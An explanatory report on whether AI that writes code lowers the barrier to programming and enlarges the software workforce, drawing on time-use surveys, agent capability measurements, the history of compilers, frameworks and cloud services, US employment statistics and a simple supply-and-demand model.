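# Will AI that writes code lower the barrier to programming and increase the supply of software workers?

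## What would count as a lower barrier and a larger supply

For most of the history of computing, anyone who wanted a new program had to learn a programming language or pay somebody who knew one. Since 2021 companies have sold tools that write code from a description in ordinary language. The tools run on language models, which are computer systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Many people expect these tools to open programming to newcomers, and some expect the number of software workers to grow as a result. Here, a software worker is someone who earns a living mainly by building, testing or running software, as an employee or a freelancer.

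A lower barrier to programming and a larger supply of software workers are separate expectations. A nurse who uses a chatbot to make a working app has got past some barrier, but she may still be unable to program, and no employer has offered her a programming job.

### What software workers do

Writing code is only part of a software developer's job. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, a page of the government's career handbook, lists other duties: working out what users need, designing each piece of a system, planning how the pieces will fit together, testing, documenting, and maintaining the program after release. Developers also review one another's code before adding it to the product, and they deploy it, installing it on the machines where customers will use it. The Bureau does not regard writing code as a developer's main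 responsibility, partly because it counts "computer programmers" as a separate occupation.

Estimates of how much time coding takes vary widely. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 developers at Microsoft in mid-2024 how many hours they spent on each of sixteen activities. Coding took about 11% of the week, meetings and other communication 12%, debugging (finding and fixing errors) 9%, design 6% and code review 5%. Only 8% of the developers invited replied, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security push. Participants in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) put writing code at 29%, meetings at 17%, debugging at 14% and running tests at 10%. Much depends on how broadly coding is defined. According to *Knowledge Activation* (2026), surveys that divide the week into narrow categories find 11–16% for active coding, while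 a broad definition that includes debugging and tidying up old code gives more than 60%.

The share of the week spent writing code limits how much a worker can gain from writing it faster. If a tool cut that time to nothing, a worker who had spent 11% of the week coding could do about 1.12 times as much (1 ÷ 0.89), and one who had spent 29% could do about 1.4 times as much. To double a worker's output, the tool would also have to take over debugging and running tests, which together with coding make up 53% of the week in the 2026 study.

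AI coding tools also create work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) uses labelled screen recordings of 74 tasks, some with AI allowed and some without. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time coding and looking things up, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the model and reviewing its output.

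### How a model writes a program

A model writes a program as it writes any other text, one short fragment at a time. It takes in the text so far (an instruction, perhaps some existing code), computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until it reaches a stopping point. This procedure does not run the program or check that it works.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) described Codex, the OpenAI model that started the present wave of AI that writes code. They trained it on 159 gigabytes of Python code from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. To test it, they wrote 164 small problems, each with several unit tests, which automatically run a program on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Codex solved 28.8%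 of the problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3, an earlier general-purpose model, solved none.

In the same paper, a refined version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt each. When the researchers let it make a hundred attempts at each problem and used unit tests to find a correct one, it solved 77.5%. When they instead picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. Much of the benefit of extra attempts therefore came from being able to tell a working program from a broken one, which beginners find hard.

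The tools have since taken over more and more of this checking. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021 and running on a version of Codex, was a form of autocomplete that proposed the next few lines as a programmer typed in an editor. The user had to know where the code belonged and whether the proposal was any good. Chat programs, which spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, could answer a question with a whole piece of code and an explanation. The user still had to copy the code across, run it, and paste any error message back into the chat. Both are coding assistants, tools that suggest, explain or edit code while a person works.

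A coding agent does the copying, running and pasting itself. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, explains that engineers usually combine a model with a "scaffold". This is ordinary software that gives the model tools and manages the exchange between them. The model produces a command, such as one to open a file or run a test. The scaffold carries it out and feeds the result back as new text, and the model produces the next command, which can continue for many steps. OpenAI launched an agent of this kind in May 2025, reusing the name Codex.

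App builders put an agent behind a simple web page and add hosting and a database, so the user can describe an app and see it appear. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for working in roughly this way. The user accepts whatever the model writes without reading it, pastes in error messages without comment, and judges the result by whether it seems to work. Karpathy thought this was fine for "throwaway weekend projects". Some people now use the term for almost any programming by description. The narrow sense, making software with little or no reading of the code, is more useful for thinking about barriers because it describes something that people who cannot read code can do.

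### What the tools can do in late 2026

METR measures AI agents by their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled human's time, at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for its successor, released two and a half months later. The second estimate was very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours), mainly because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

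Agents can now finish many software tasks that would take a professional more than a working day. METR cautions that its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a success criterion that a computer can check, and that the human times are those of a capable person new to the project rather than someone who knows the system well. In November 2026 it added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's report that, with these tasks included, some abilities were still growing exponentially but models remained weaker where the work called for judgement. When METR had models design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of them useful.

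OpenAI's internal figures are similarly uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimate that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and October, the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise is not a reliable measure of improved ability. These are also specialised tasks at an AI laboratory, and an app for one hospital ward should be much easier to build.

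### Three barriers, and a nurse who meets them

"The barrier to programming" can mean at least three things. The production barrier is what a person must know, spend or have access to before they can get working software made. Ready-made code and rented computing had been lowering this barrier for decades before language models. The learning barrier is the time, money and difficulty involved in learning a software worker's skills. The hiring barrier is what an employer requires before giving someone a first software job.

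A nurse who has to draw up the shifts for her ward might want an app to do it. In the American Nurses Association's *Innovation in Nurse Scheduling*, a nurse recalls that a 28-day schedule for one small floor took more than a twelve-hour shift to write. Every shift needed people with particular certificates, a qualified charge nurse and a mix of experienced and new staff, which came to more than 7,000 variables. She got a program because her husband, an engineering student, could code. For a nurse without that help, the production barrier was the price of hiring a developer.

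By late 2026 she can describe those rules to an app builder and have something to try the same week. Bhavyadeep's *How a Travel ICU Nurse Built a Nursing Certification Prep App* describes an intensive-care nurse with no coding background who made an exam-preparation app for under $1,000. The story comes from the company that sold the tool, so it is evidence that this can happen, but not of how often it does. Problems tend to arise when an app has to connect to other systems. Li, in an undated newsletter, describes building a prototype of a meeting scheduler in four or five hours and then getting stuck on the Google sign-in until a son who is a professional software developer helped. Our nurse could get stuck in the same way when she tries to connect her app to the hospital's staff records. She would probably notice a night shift without a charge nurse, but she might not notice that outsiders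 can read her colleagues' phone numbers.

The learning barrier may have fallen for her too, if she asks the tool to explain each part and works through the answers. But she can get her scheduling app without doing any of that, and then she won't have learned how to program.

Suppose the nurse likes this work and applies for a junior role, meaning one for people with two years' experience or less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists a bachelor's degree in computing or a related field as the typical requirement, and making an app does not give her one. Her app may also count for less than it would have ten years ago, since the other applicants can make apps too. In 2021, Chen and colleagues already expected Codex to do well on interview-style coding questions and thought employers might reconsider how they screen applicants. Employers who no longer trust sample projects or coding tests may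 rely on degrees and past jobs instead, in which case the lower production barrier would raise the hiring barrier for her.

### Three meanings of "more software workers"

The nurse would count toward a rise in the number of people making software. The nurse would also count as an end-user programmer, someone who makes software to help with another job, like an accountant who writes a script to reconcile invoices. The nearest statistics are user numbers from the tool companies and surveys of whether people write code at work. User numbers mix professionals with amateurs, count a person with three accounts three times, and include people who tried a tool once and gave up. A private tool that one hospital ward uses every day may not appear in any public count of software.

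A rise in the number of people seeking software work is closer to what economists call labour supply, which is how many people offer to do the work at each level of pay. The median American developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, against $50,980 for all workers. If more people applied because that gap had widened, supply in the economist's sense would not have changed. If more people applied at the same pay because programming had become easier to learn, supply would have grown. Researchers can look at enrolment in computing degrees, applications per vacancy and the number of job-seekers. Enrolment misses people who teach themselves, and students enrol years before they look for work. Applications are a poor guide when one person can send hundreds, and unemployment figures that sort people by their last job leave out anyone who has never had a software job.

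Employment is the easiest of the three to count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports 1,717,800 US software developer jobs and 187,600 tester and quality analyst jobs in 2025, and projects that the combined total will grow 10% by 2035. Its job count classifies a nurse who makes software as a nurse, however much she makes, and its pay figures omit the self-employed. More importantly, employment depends on how many workers employers want as well as how many people are willing to do the work, so a rise in jobs does not show that supply has grown.

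Total employment is also a poor measure of how many newcomers enter the occupation. The Bureau projects about 106,100 openings a year over the decade but growth of only about 18,500 jobs a year, so most openings would come from people leaving the occupation. Even if software employment didn't grow, tens of thousands of newcomers could enter each year, provided employers filled those openings with beginners.

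### The question in 2021

OpenAI's researchers raised most of these points when they introduced Codex. In an appendix on economic effects, which they call "highly preliminary", Chen and colleagues expected Codex to reduce the cost of producing software somewhat, but saw two limits. Making software also involves tasks other than writing code, such as conferring with colleagues and writing specifications. And somebody must still state precisely what the program should do and review what the model returns, so even a perfectly accurate model would not bring the labour cost of writing code to zero. They did not forecast the effect on jobs. They thought such tools might displace some programmers, make others more efficient, or produce a large amount of sloppier code that would take more work to review and test later.

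"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" has three sentences on people outside engineering. It says code generation could "widen the base of people who are able to move into programming", or change which skills new programmers need to learn. It suggests this could happen because Codex may make it easier to work with an unfamiliar body of code or an unfamiliar language. That is an odd fit, since it describes people who already program in another language at least as well as people who have never programmed. The paper also suggests that the models may make it simpler to build tools for repetitive tasks in non-engineering jobs. As in the nurse's case, people who build such tools do not change occupation.

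The appendix therefore supports the hope of a larger workforce less than its phrase "lowering the barrier to building software" might suggest. It calls for research on whether such models reduce barriers to entering the field, including how they affect the way programmers learn and advance. Manning, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) followed up eight months later with *A Research Agenda for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Code Generation Models*, which invited outside researchers to study the effects on workers, firms and society.

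There are now three competing views. The first is that cheaper code lowers the price of software, customers want much more of it, and the extra demand draws newcomers into software jobs. The second is that coding agents and end-user programmers, such as nurses and accountants, take over the work, so the world gets more software without more software workers. The third is that employers give agents the simple tasks beginners used to learn on, so a first software job becomes harder to get even as making software becomes easier.

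## How frameworks, cloud services and reused code opened programming to more people

Programming became easier many times before language models could write code, yet the number of programmers kept growing. Tim O'Reilly, who publishes programming books, argues from this history that AI will not end the occupation. He says each improvement made software cheaper and so raised demand for programmers. The earlier tools reduced what a beginner had to know or buy, but it is less clear that they explain the growth of the workforce.

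### Compilers and COBOL

A computer's processor carries out only very simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or copying a value to a place in memory. In the 1940s and early 1950s, programmers wrote these instructions directly, or in a shorthand close to them, and had to work around each machine's limits. *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over* (Ensmenger, 2003) describes programmers who positioned instructions on a rotating memory drum so that each would pass the reading head just when the machine needed it.

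The pioneers of computing expected writing code to be clerical work. Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann, whose textbooks trained the first programmers, divided the job between a planner, who designed the method, and a "coder", who wrote it out for the machine. This division broke down on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. The coders often had to go back to the mathematics of the problem to finish the code, and some scientists eventually left the whole job to them.

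A compiler is a program that translates a more readable language into machine instructions. In 1957 IBM released FORTRAN, one of the first successful compilers, which let engineers write something close to algebra. Backus (1958) reported in *Automatic Programming* that one FORTRAN statement produced about seven machine instructions on average. A contract programming firm that kept careful records found that each working instruction cost about a quarter as much as before. Programming and debugging had made up half to three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem on a computer, so that saving would have cut the whole cost by 38–56%. Backus managed the department that made FORTRAN, and the records came from a single firm. Users evidently saw a benefit, though, because within eighteen months FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions at the sixty or so sites that had it.

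COBOL, which followed in 1960, was for business programs and used English words. According to a 2013 review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine of Ensmenger's later book, such a language could in theory let managers understand programs and replace their programmers with cheaper staff. COBOL fell short of that, and by Ensmenger's account, languages that some people hoped would eliminate skilled programmers instead raised their status, because programmers could spend less time on machine details and more on design.

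In 1965 Willis Ware, an industry analyst, estimated that at least half the hours in a project went into analysing and defining the problem, work that no improvement in the programming language would shorten. By 1967 the United States had at least 100,000 programmers, and industry observers thought it needed 50,000 more immediately.

The new languages made the trade easier to learn. Roger Clarke, an information-systems consultant, says that programmers in the 1970s wrote about as many lines a day as earlier programmers had, but each line did more and the job required less skill.

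### Programs made in the office

By 1981 companies were asking for more programs than their specialists could write. EDP Analyzer's *'Programming' by End Users* (1981), an issue of a trade newsletter, described one remedy, systems that let office staff produce their own reports. The user mainly stated what the report should contain, and the software worked out the steps that someone would have to spell out in an ordinary programming language. An administrator at a professional society with 13 employees set up its membership files without a programmer. A vice president at Scholastic, a publisher, had a system for analysing sales calls running in less than a week, and thought conventional methods would probably have taken months.

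But these users already had some computing experience. The vice president had once run Scholastic's data processing. Dart Industries, a large holding company, first trained staff who had some experience with computers. The course lasted three mornings and an afternoon, and about 25 people had taken it by the time of the report. Dart's specialists passed some of the reporting work to them and kept the larger, more complex systems.

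Around the same time, James Martin, a computing consultant, published "Application Development Without Programmers". In the preface, which Willison quotes in *Application development without programmers*, Martin observed that computers had become cheaper than people and that the number of programmers per computer was shrinking fast. He concluded that most computers "will have to work at least in part without programmers".

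Martin was right about the ratio, since hardly anyone who owns a computer today employs a programmer to run it. But people still have to write the software, even though copying it costs almost nothing and a program written by a few people can run on millions of computers. *Occupations in Information Technology* (Beckhusen, 2016) reports that the US Census Bureau counted 781,000 workers in computer occupations in 1980 and 1.5 million in 1990.

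Martin's hope that office staff would do more for themselves came true mainly through the spreadsheet. VisiCalc, the first popular one for personal computers, appeared in 1979. The user types a formula into a cell, and the program recalculates every figure that depends on it. An accountant still has to get the formula right, but no longer needs to know how to store the data, order the calculations or display the results, which a programmer would once have had to write code to do.

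Low-code and no-code builders, which spread in the 2010s, apply a similar idea to whole applications. The user arranges forms, tables and buttons on a screen and sets rules such as "send this request to the manager if it is over $500". Low-code builders also let the user write some code. These products suit common office needs well because their makers have already programmed for them. A user who needs something else has to change the requirement, buy another product or find a programmer.

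### Reused code and borrowed answers

For people who did write code, the largest change was that they could take much more of it from others. A library is a collection of ready-made code for some purpose, such as drawing charts or reading dates. Much of this code is open source, which means anyone may use, read and change it. Package managers made libraries much easier to install by letting a programmer download a library, and all the other libraries it needs, with one command.

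A framework goes further and supplies the basic structure of a program. Web frameworks such as Ruby on Rails, released in 2004, already contain the code that receives a visitor's request, finds the right records in a database and sends back a page. The programmer adds the parts specific to the site. A beginner can therefore build a site without knowing how to write a web server, but has to learn where each piece goes in the framework. Rickard (2023) writes in *AI Means More Developers* that, as a result, the average developer can now work without knowing how to administer a Linux server or manage a program's memory by hand.

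Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site that opened in 2008, reduced the need for an experienced colleague nearby. A beginner could paste an error message into a search engine and often find that someone had already asked about it. A commenter on The Computer Boys' *How many programmers are there?*, a post on Ensmenger's website, counted about 1.17 million people worldwide who had used Stack Overflow in 2012.

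The value of free code is hard to estimate. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, reports and criticises a well-known attempt by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. They estimated that rewriting the most widely used open-source packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If open-source software did not exist and every company had to write its own version of each package it used, they estimated that the cost would be $8.8 trillion. Since companies were spending about $3.4 trillion a year on software, they concluded that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much without open source. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* puts the value to users at $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion, depending on the assumptions.

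Whitacre objects that companies would not all rewrite the same code, because some firm would write each package once and sell it to the rest. The researchers tested this assumption in an appendix and got only $177 million. That figure is also hard to accept, because it is about 4% of their own estimate of the cost of rewriting the code once, and a firm that charged so little would lose money.

The scenario behind the $8.8 trillion figure fits a newcomer's situation, even if the figure is a poor forecast. A person building a first app alone, with no libraries to download and no money to buy them, would have to write everything or give up. Most would give up, and neither estimate includes that loss.

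### Rented servers

A program that serves many people over the internet also needs machines to run on. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who recalls that an internet company in the 1990s had to buy servers, networking equipment, databases and storage systems "just to get up and running". In 2006 Amazon began to rent out storage and computing in small amounts through Amazon Web Services. Andreessen estimated that new firms paid 100 to 1,000 times less for each unit of computing than their predecessors had.

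Cloud services made it cheaper to find out whether an idea works. But renting computers costs more per unit than owning them, so a firm that succeeds may save nothing in the end. Dropbox, the file-storage company, kept its customers' files on Amazon's machines until 2015 and then moved them to its own.

Ewens and colleagues use a simple model to show why this matters. Suppose an investor pays X for a first trial. If the trial goes well, the investor pays a further Y for a chance s of a final payoff V. The investment is worth making only if the trial's chance of going well is above X ÷ (sV − Y). With X at $4 million, Y at $10 million, s at 40% and V at $100 million, the threshold is 4 ÷ 30, or about 13%. If the first trial costs only $2 million, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a start-up whose trial has a 10% chance of going well can now get funding.

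To test this, the researchers compared the first funding rounds of 8,961 start-ups between 2002 and 2010. Some were in sectors where cloud services were useful, such as software and online retail, and others were in sectors where they were not, such as drugs and semiconductors. After 2006, first rounds in the sectors suited to the cloud were 15–27% smaller than expected from the trend in the other sectors, or roughly $670,000 to $1.3 million less. The number of firms receiving a first round rose from about 375 a year to over 700 in those sectors, and from 350 to about 450 in the others. Firms that survived for three years or more had raised as much money in total as before.

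Founders in the cloud-friendly sectors also became younger and less experienced. Their firms failed more often, but those that reached a second round of funding had gained more in value. So when starting a firm became cheaper, investors did back people they would earlier have turned away. The comparison between sectors makes this better evidence than most of the history of programming tools offers. But it covers only founders with professional investors, and the researchers did not count how many programmers the extra firms hired or how many of the founders could program.

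### A curtain shop in 1998, 2012 and 2026

A small web shop that sells made-to-measure curtains needs product pages, a basket, card payments and confirmation emails, much like any other web shop. Its pricing is unusual. A window with a 200 cm rail takes about 400 cm of fabric, because curtains hang in folds. If the fabric comes in 137 cm widths, that is 2.92 widths, so the workshop has to charge for three. The table shows what someone building the shop as a custom program would typically have needed at each date.

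| | 1998 | 2012 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To write | Web pages, the basket, order storage, emails and the pricing rule | The pricing rule, the page design and code to connect ready-made parts | A description of the shop and its pricing rule, then corrections; a coding agent writes the code |
| To buy | A server or space on one, a web address, a security certificate and a card-payment account with a bank | A rented server, a web address and a payment company's fee on each sale | An agent or app-builder subscription, hosting, a web address and payment fees |
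| To understand | HTML (the language of web pages), a scripting language, databases, server settings and how to keep card numbers safe | A framework, its add-ons, the payment company's instructions and how to look up errors | How to price curtains, how to test an order, who can see customers' addresses and when to get help |

In 1998 the pricing rule would have been a small part of the code, because most of the work went into things every shop needed. By 2012 the owner's programmer could download most of those things. Taking card payments had been difficult and risky to program, but O'Reilly notes that services such as Stripe made it possible with minimal programming expertise. The pricing rule was then one of the few parts somebody had to write from scratch.

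Even in 1998, some shops could sell online without a custom program. Viaweb, which Yahoo bought that year, let shopkeepers build an online shop by filling in forms in a web browser, and Shopify offered a more polished service from 2006. Someone selling mugs at a fixed price could have opened a shop in 2012 without writing any code, so AI makes much less difference to that person than to the curtain seller. AI lowers the production barrier mainly in cases that ready-made products don't cover, such as prices that depend on the width of a window.

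At all three dates, somebody has to know that the workshop cannot sell 2.92 widths of fabric, and has to tell the programmer or the machine. Ware thought no programming language could remove this work.

### How many programmers there have been

The number of computer workers in the United States grew about tenfold between 1970 and 2014, according to Beckhusen. There were 450,000 in 1970, when computers were mostly large machines in governments, laboratories and factories. That number rose to 3.4 million in 2000, 4.0 million in 2010 and 4.6 million in 2014, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 2.9%. These figures include support staff, network administrators and managers. Only about a quarter of the workers counted in 2014, 1.1 million people, were software developers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports 1.7 million developer jobs for 2025, which suggests that growth continued,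 although the two counts use different methods.

Official statistics distinguish "computer programmers", who mostly write code, from developers, who also design the software. Fortune (2025) reports that the number of programmers in the United States rose from more than 300,000 in 1980 to over 700,000 at its peak in the early 2000s, then fell by about half by 2025. Total US employment grew by nearly 75% over the same 45 years.

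Some of the apparent shift from coders to designers may reflect new job labels rather than better tools. On The Computer Boys, Ensmenger points out that the government began tracking programmers in 1972 and changed its categories in 1983 and again in 2000, and thinks that some of the missing programmers "simply got recategorized". Current counts also disagree. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives 121,200 computer programmer jobs for 2024, about a third of Fortune's figure for 2025. The total across software jobs is a safer guide to the long-run trend than the count for any one job title.

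### Did easier tools cause the growth?

The software workforce grew as tools improved, but other changes also raised demand for programmers. Beckhusen links the growth to the spread of computers. Annual sales of personal computers rose from about 40,000 in 1976 to nearly 20 million in 1990, and the share of American households with a computer rose from 8% in 1984 to 85% in 2014. The internet then gave almost every business a reason to want a website. These changes would have raised demand even if programmers had kept using the languages of 1960, though they would have produced less.

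Pay suggests that employers' demand ran ahead of the supply of programmers for most of this history. In 1967 a magazine article quoted by Ensmenger reported that competition had made programming probably the best-paid technical occupation in the country. In 1981 EDP Analyzer blamed a shortage of specialists for soaring salaries and staff turnover. In 2025 the median developer still earned about 2.7 times as much as the median worker. If easier tools had mainly brought newcomers into the trade, programmers should have become easier to hire and their pay should have come under pressure.

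This is compatible with O'Reilly's argument, since cheaper software could have been a reason for the demand. But cheaper hardware would have had a similar effect, and the two can't be separated by comparing the United States with a country that had computers but no compilers, because there wasn't one. FRED's *Employed full time*, a series of official employment figures, also shows a decline in the number of full-time computer programmers, from 689,000 in 2000 to 492,000 in 2003. Tools did not get worse in those years, but the internet boom had collapsed and customers had less money to spend.

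Each new tool also gave programmers something else to learn. In *Complexity & Verification*, a dissertation on the history of programming, Zepcevski argues that people developed FORTRAN and COBOL in response to growing complexity, and that these languages then added to it. The web went through a similar cycle. At first, O'Reilly writes, anyone could build a simple web application with minimal skill. Successful sites then became so complex that the work split into frontend programming, for what the visitor sees, and backend programming, for what happens on the server. The Census Bureau had three categories of computer worker in 1970 and twelve in 2010, including web developers and database administrators.

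Frameworks, cloud services and reused code made software easier to produce, but they did not make it equally easier to learn enough to get a programming job. A student in 2012 could make in a weekend what might have taken a professional weeks to write in 1998, but employers in 2012 expected more than that. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still says that developers must keep up with new tools and languages throughout their careers.

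### What code models take from the older tools, and what they change

AI that writes code relies heavily on these earlier tools. Codex was trained on millions of projects that programmers had shared publicly. When a coding agent builds the curtain shop, it can use an existing library for the basket and a payment company's service to take card payments, then put the shop on a rented server. In 2023, Rickard expected hosting services and frameworks to let less experienced developers deploy programs partly written by AI that they could not have launched alone.

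Some economists worry that AI will reduce the supply of free code. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) presents a model in which maintainers of open-source packages benefit from direct contact with users, for example when a well-known package brings its author paid work. When an agent chooses and installs the packages, fewer users read the documentation or deal with the maintainers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on the practice, adds that a typical vibe coder does not read the packages and so does not report bugs in them. In the economists' model, maintainers then have less reason to share their work, and the loss outweighs the gain in productivity. This result is theoretical and assumes that maintainers will keep earning their rewards this way, but companies that need a package could pay for its upkeep directly.

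Code models also differ from compilers in how they treat the user's words. FORTRAN programmers did not have to read the machine instructions the compiler produced, so leaving some code unread is not new. But they could read their own FORTRAN, which stated exactly what the program would do. The compiler translated it by fixed rules, and when a statement broke the rules, it printed the statement with a note on the type of error. Spreadsheets and no-code builders also let people work without conventional code, within the limits of the formulas and options they offered.

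A code model accepts any description, however vague, and is not confined to a list of options. If the description leaves something out, the model has to guess. If the owner of the curtain shop forgets to mention that fabric comes in whole widths, the model may round up, because it has learned from other programs that do, or it may charge for 2.92 widths. No error message appears in either case. An owner who cannot read the code has to place test orders and check the prices by hand to find out which it did.

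## The case that cheaper coding will draw more people into software jobs

People who expect AI to enlarge the software workforce argue that when a machine writes the code, people need fewer skills to make software, so more of them can offer to do the work. They expect software to get cheaper, because each worker will produce more and face more competitors. Buyers would then order so much more that employers would need extra staff, even though each program takes less labour. Most of the disagreement is about how much more buyers will order. If they order only a little more, the same tools will reduce the number of jobs.

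### Who expects more developers

Laurie Voss, a web developer who co-founded the package manager company npm, predicted in *AI's effects on programming jobs* (2025) that AI would create "many, many more programmers". These newcomers would think in a structured way and know roughly how the parts of a program fit together, but they would know little of any programming language. They would start by writing prompts and learn the underlying details when they needed them. Voss expected them to earn less, on average, than today's programmers. Existing programmers would keep their jobs and salaries because the newcomers would mostly write software that nobody writes now. Voss also did not expect a crisis for new graduates.

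O'Reilly supposes that AI makes each programmer ten times as productive while the opportunities to use programming grow twentyfold. The world would then need twice as many programmers. O'Reilly expects some of the new work to come from AI itself, such as building AI agents for companies that want them to deal with customers. Bret Taylor, whose company Sierra builds such agents, told O'Reilly that Sierra has to assign a team of engineers to each of its own customers. But the twentyfold growth is an assumption, and if opportunities grew fivefold instead, the world would need half as many programmers as it does now.

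The largest number comes from GitHub. In *Auf Wiedersehen, GitHub ♥️*, a farewell letter to staff as chief executive, Dohmke (2025) wrote that the world would soon see "one billion developers enabled by billions of AI agents". GitHub then had just over 150 million. Dohmke and Cheatham, in *The Road to One Billion Developers*, gave 2030 as the deadline, while Ndlovu (2024), in *Inside GitHub's plan to foster a billion developers*, reported a plan to get there within a decade. Ndlovu presents the billion as a goal for GitHub's user base. That includes students and hobbyists, so reaching the goal might hardly change the number of people earning a living from software.

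Several of these people have a commercial interest in AI. GitHub sells Copilot, which accounted for more than 40% of the company's revenue growth, according to Sequoia Capital's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot*. O'Reilly's article ends with an advertisement for his company's event on coding with AI, and Voss works in AI evaluation. Brookings' *How AI-powered software development may affect labor markets*, an early paper from a US think tank, suggested that the tools could help more people move into technology careers, and it discloses that one of its authors worked for GitHub. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, makes a similar argument about demand but has no such product to promote.

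Voss (2026) revises the prediction in *AI has torched the market for junior programmers*. Voss now thinks that many more people are making software, as predicted, but that they hold other jobs and the market for junior programmers has collapsed. Voss still expects demand for software to keep growing.

### Software that nobody has paid for

Much of the case for the last step rests on how bad everyday software is. Voss points to the websites of dentists, insurers and government departments, and says these organisations know better software exists but won't pay for it at current prices. In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Voss (2026) also assumes that people's need for software has no upper limit for at least the next ten years.

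*AI Will Create More Developers, Not Less*, an essay by someone who has worked and invested in open-source businesses, argues that the number of developers will grow as long as readers can name products or services they use that ought to have better software. One example is a gym where coaches write each workout on a whiteboard and members use laminated cards to figure out how much weight to lift.

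The gym is a weaker example than it looks, because Mindbody, which the same essay mentions, already sells scheduling and office software to gyms. A gym that still uses a whiteboard may not want to pay for anything better, in which case cheaper programming won't lead it to buy software. Even if thousands of gyms did sign up, one company could serve them all with the same program.

Voss also argues that demand must be practically infinite, because otherwise developers would not be so well paid. High pay shows that developers are scarce now, but not how many of them employers would want if each could do twice as much.

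Dustin Ewers gives a more careful version of this argument in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. Businesses pay for software when they expect it to earn more than it costs, so they skip many useful projects. A firm would reject a project that would bring in $80,000 if it cost $100,000 to build, but would go ahead if the cost fell to $60,000. The effect on jobs therefore depends on how many projects are worth between $60,000 and $100,000. If the saving comes entirely from using less labour, firms have to take on about two-thirds more projects of the same size (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67) to employ the same number of people.

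Kent Beck, a programmer who writes about software development, sees two contradictory answers in economics. One is that machines replace labour, which means fewer programmers. The other is Jevons' paradox, in which people find new uses for something as it becomes cheaper, and total use can rise enough to outweigh the saving. Beck adds that a firm expecting even cheaper software next year has a reason to wait, although he thinks the urge to try something now is often stronger. He declines to predict whether there will be more programmers or fewer.

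### A model of supply and demand

A small model shows what the answer to Beck's question depends on. Let A be the amount of software one worker produces in a year, and w the worker's annual pay. If labour is the only cost and firms compete, the price of a unit of software is w/A. For example, if a worker earns $100,000 and produces ten units, the price is $10,000 a unit.

The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which purchases of software rise when its price falls by 1%. The elasticity of supply, η, is the percentage by which the number of people offering to do the work rises when pay rises by 1%. AI raises each worker's output by a and the number of people who would do the work at the same pay by s. Both a and s are in log points, which are changes in the natural logarithm. Small changes are close to percentages (0.05 is about 5%), but 0.5 means a rise of 65%.

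If pay changes by Δw, the price of software changes by Δw − a, and purchases change by −ε(Δw − a). Employers need fewer workers for each unit, so the number of workers they want changes by (ε − 1)a − εΔw. The number of people offering to work changes by s + ηΔw. Pay adjusts until the two match, which gives:

Change in pay = [(ε − 1)a − s] ÷ (ε + η)

Change in employment = [εs + η(ε − 1)a] ÷ (ε + η)

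*Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) derives equations of this form for AI's effect on any occupation. It calls the result a race between productivity, which raises pay when demand is elastic, and the loss of scarcity, which lowers pay.

The table gives the changes in log points for s = 0.2, a = 0.5 and η = 2. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates for software work.

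| Demand elasticity ε | Employment | Pay | Price of software | Software bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.68 | +0.34 |
| 1 | +0.07 | −0.07 | −0.57 | +0.57 |
| 2 | +0.35 | +0.075 | −0.425 | +0.85 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, employment falls by about 15% and pay by about 16%. At an elasticity of 2, employment grows by about 42% and pay by about 8%. With these inputs, employment grows once the elasticity exceeds about 0.83, but pay grows only once it exceeds 1.4. Between those values, more people work in software for less money. This is close to what Voss predicted in 2025, though Voss expected existing programmers to keep their salaries. O'Reilly's twentyfold growth from a tenfold gain in productivity would need an elasticity of about 1.3 if pay stayed the same and all the growth came from lower prices.

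People buy more software in every row of the table, including the one where jobs disappear. A boom in new apps is therefore weak evidence that the software workforce will grow.

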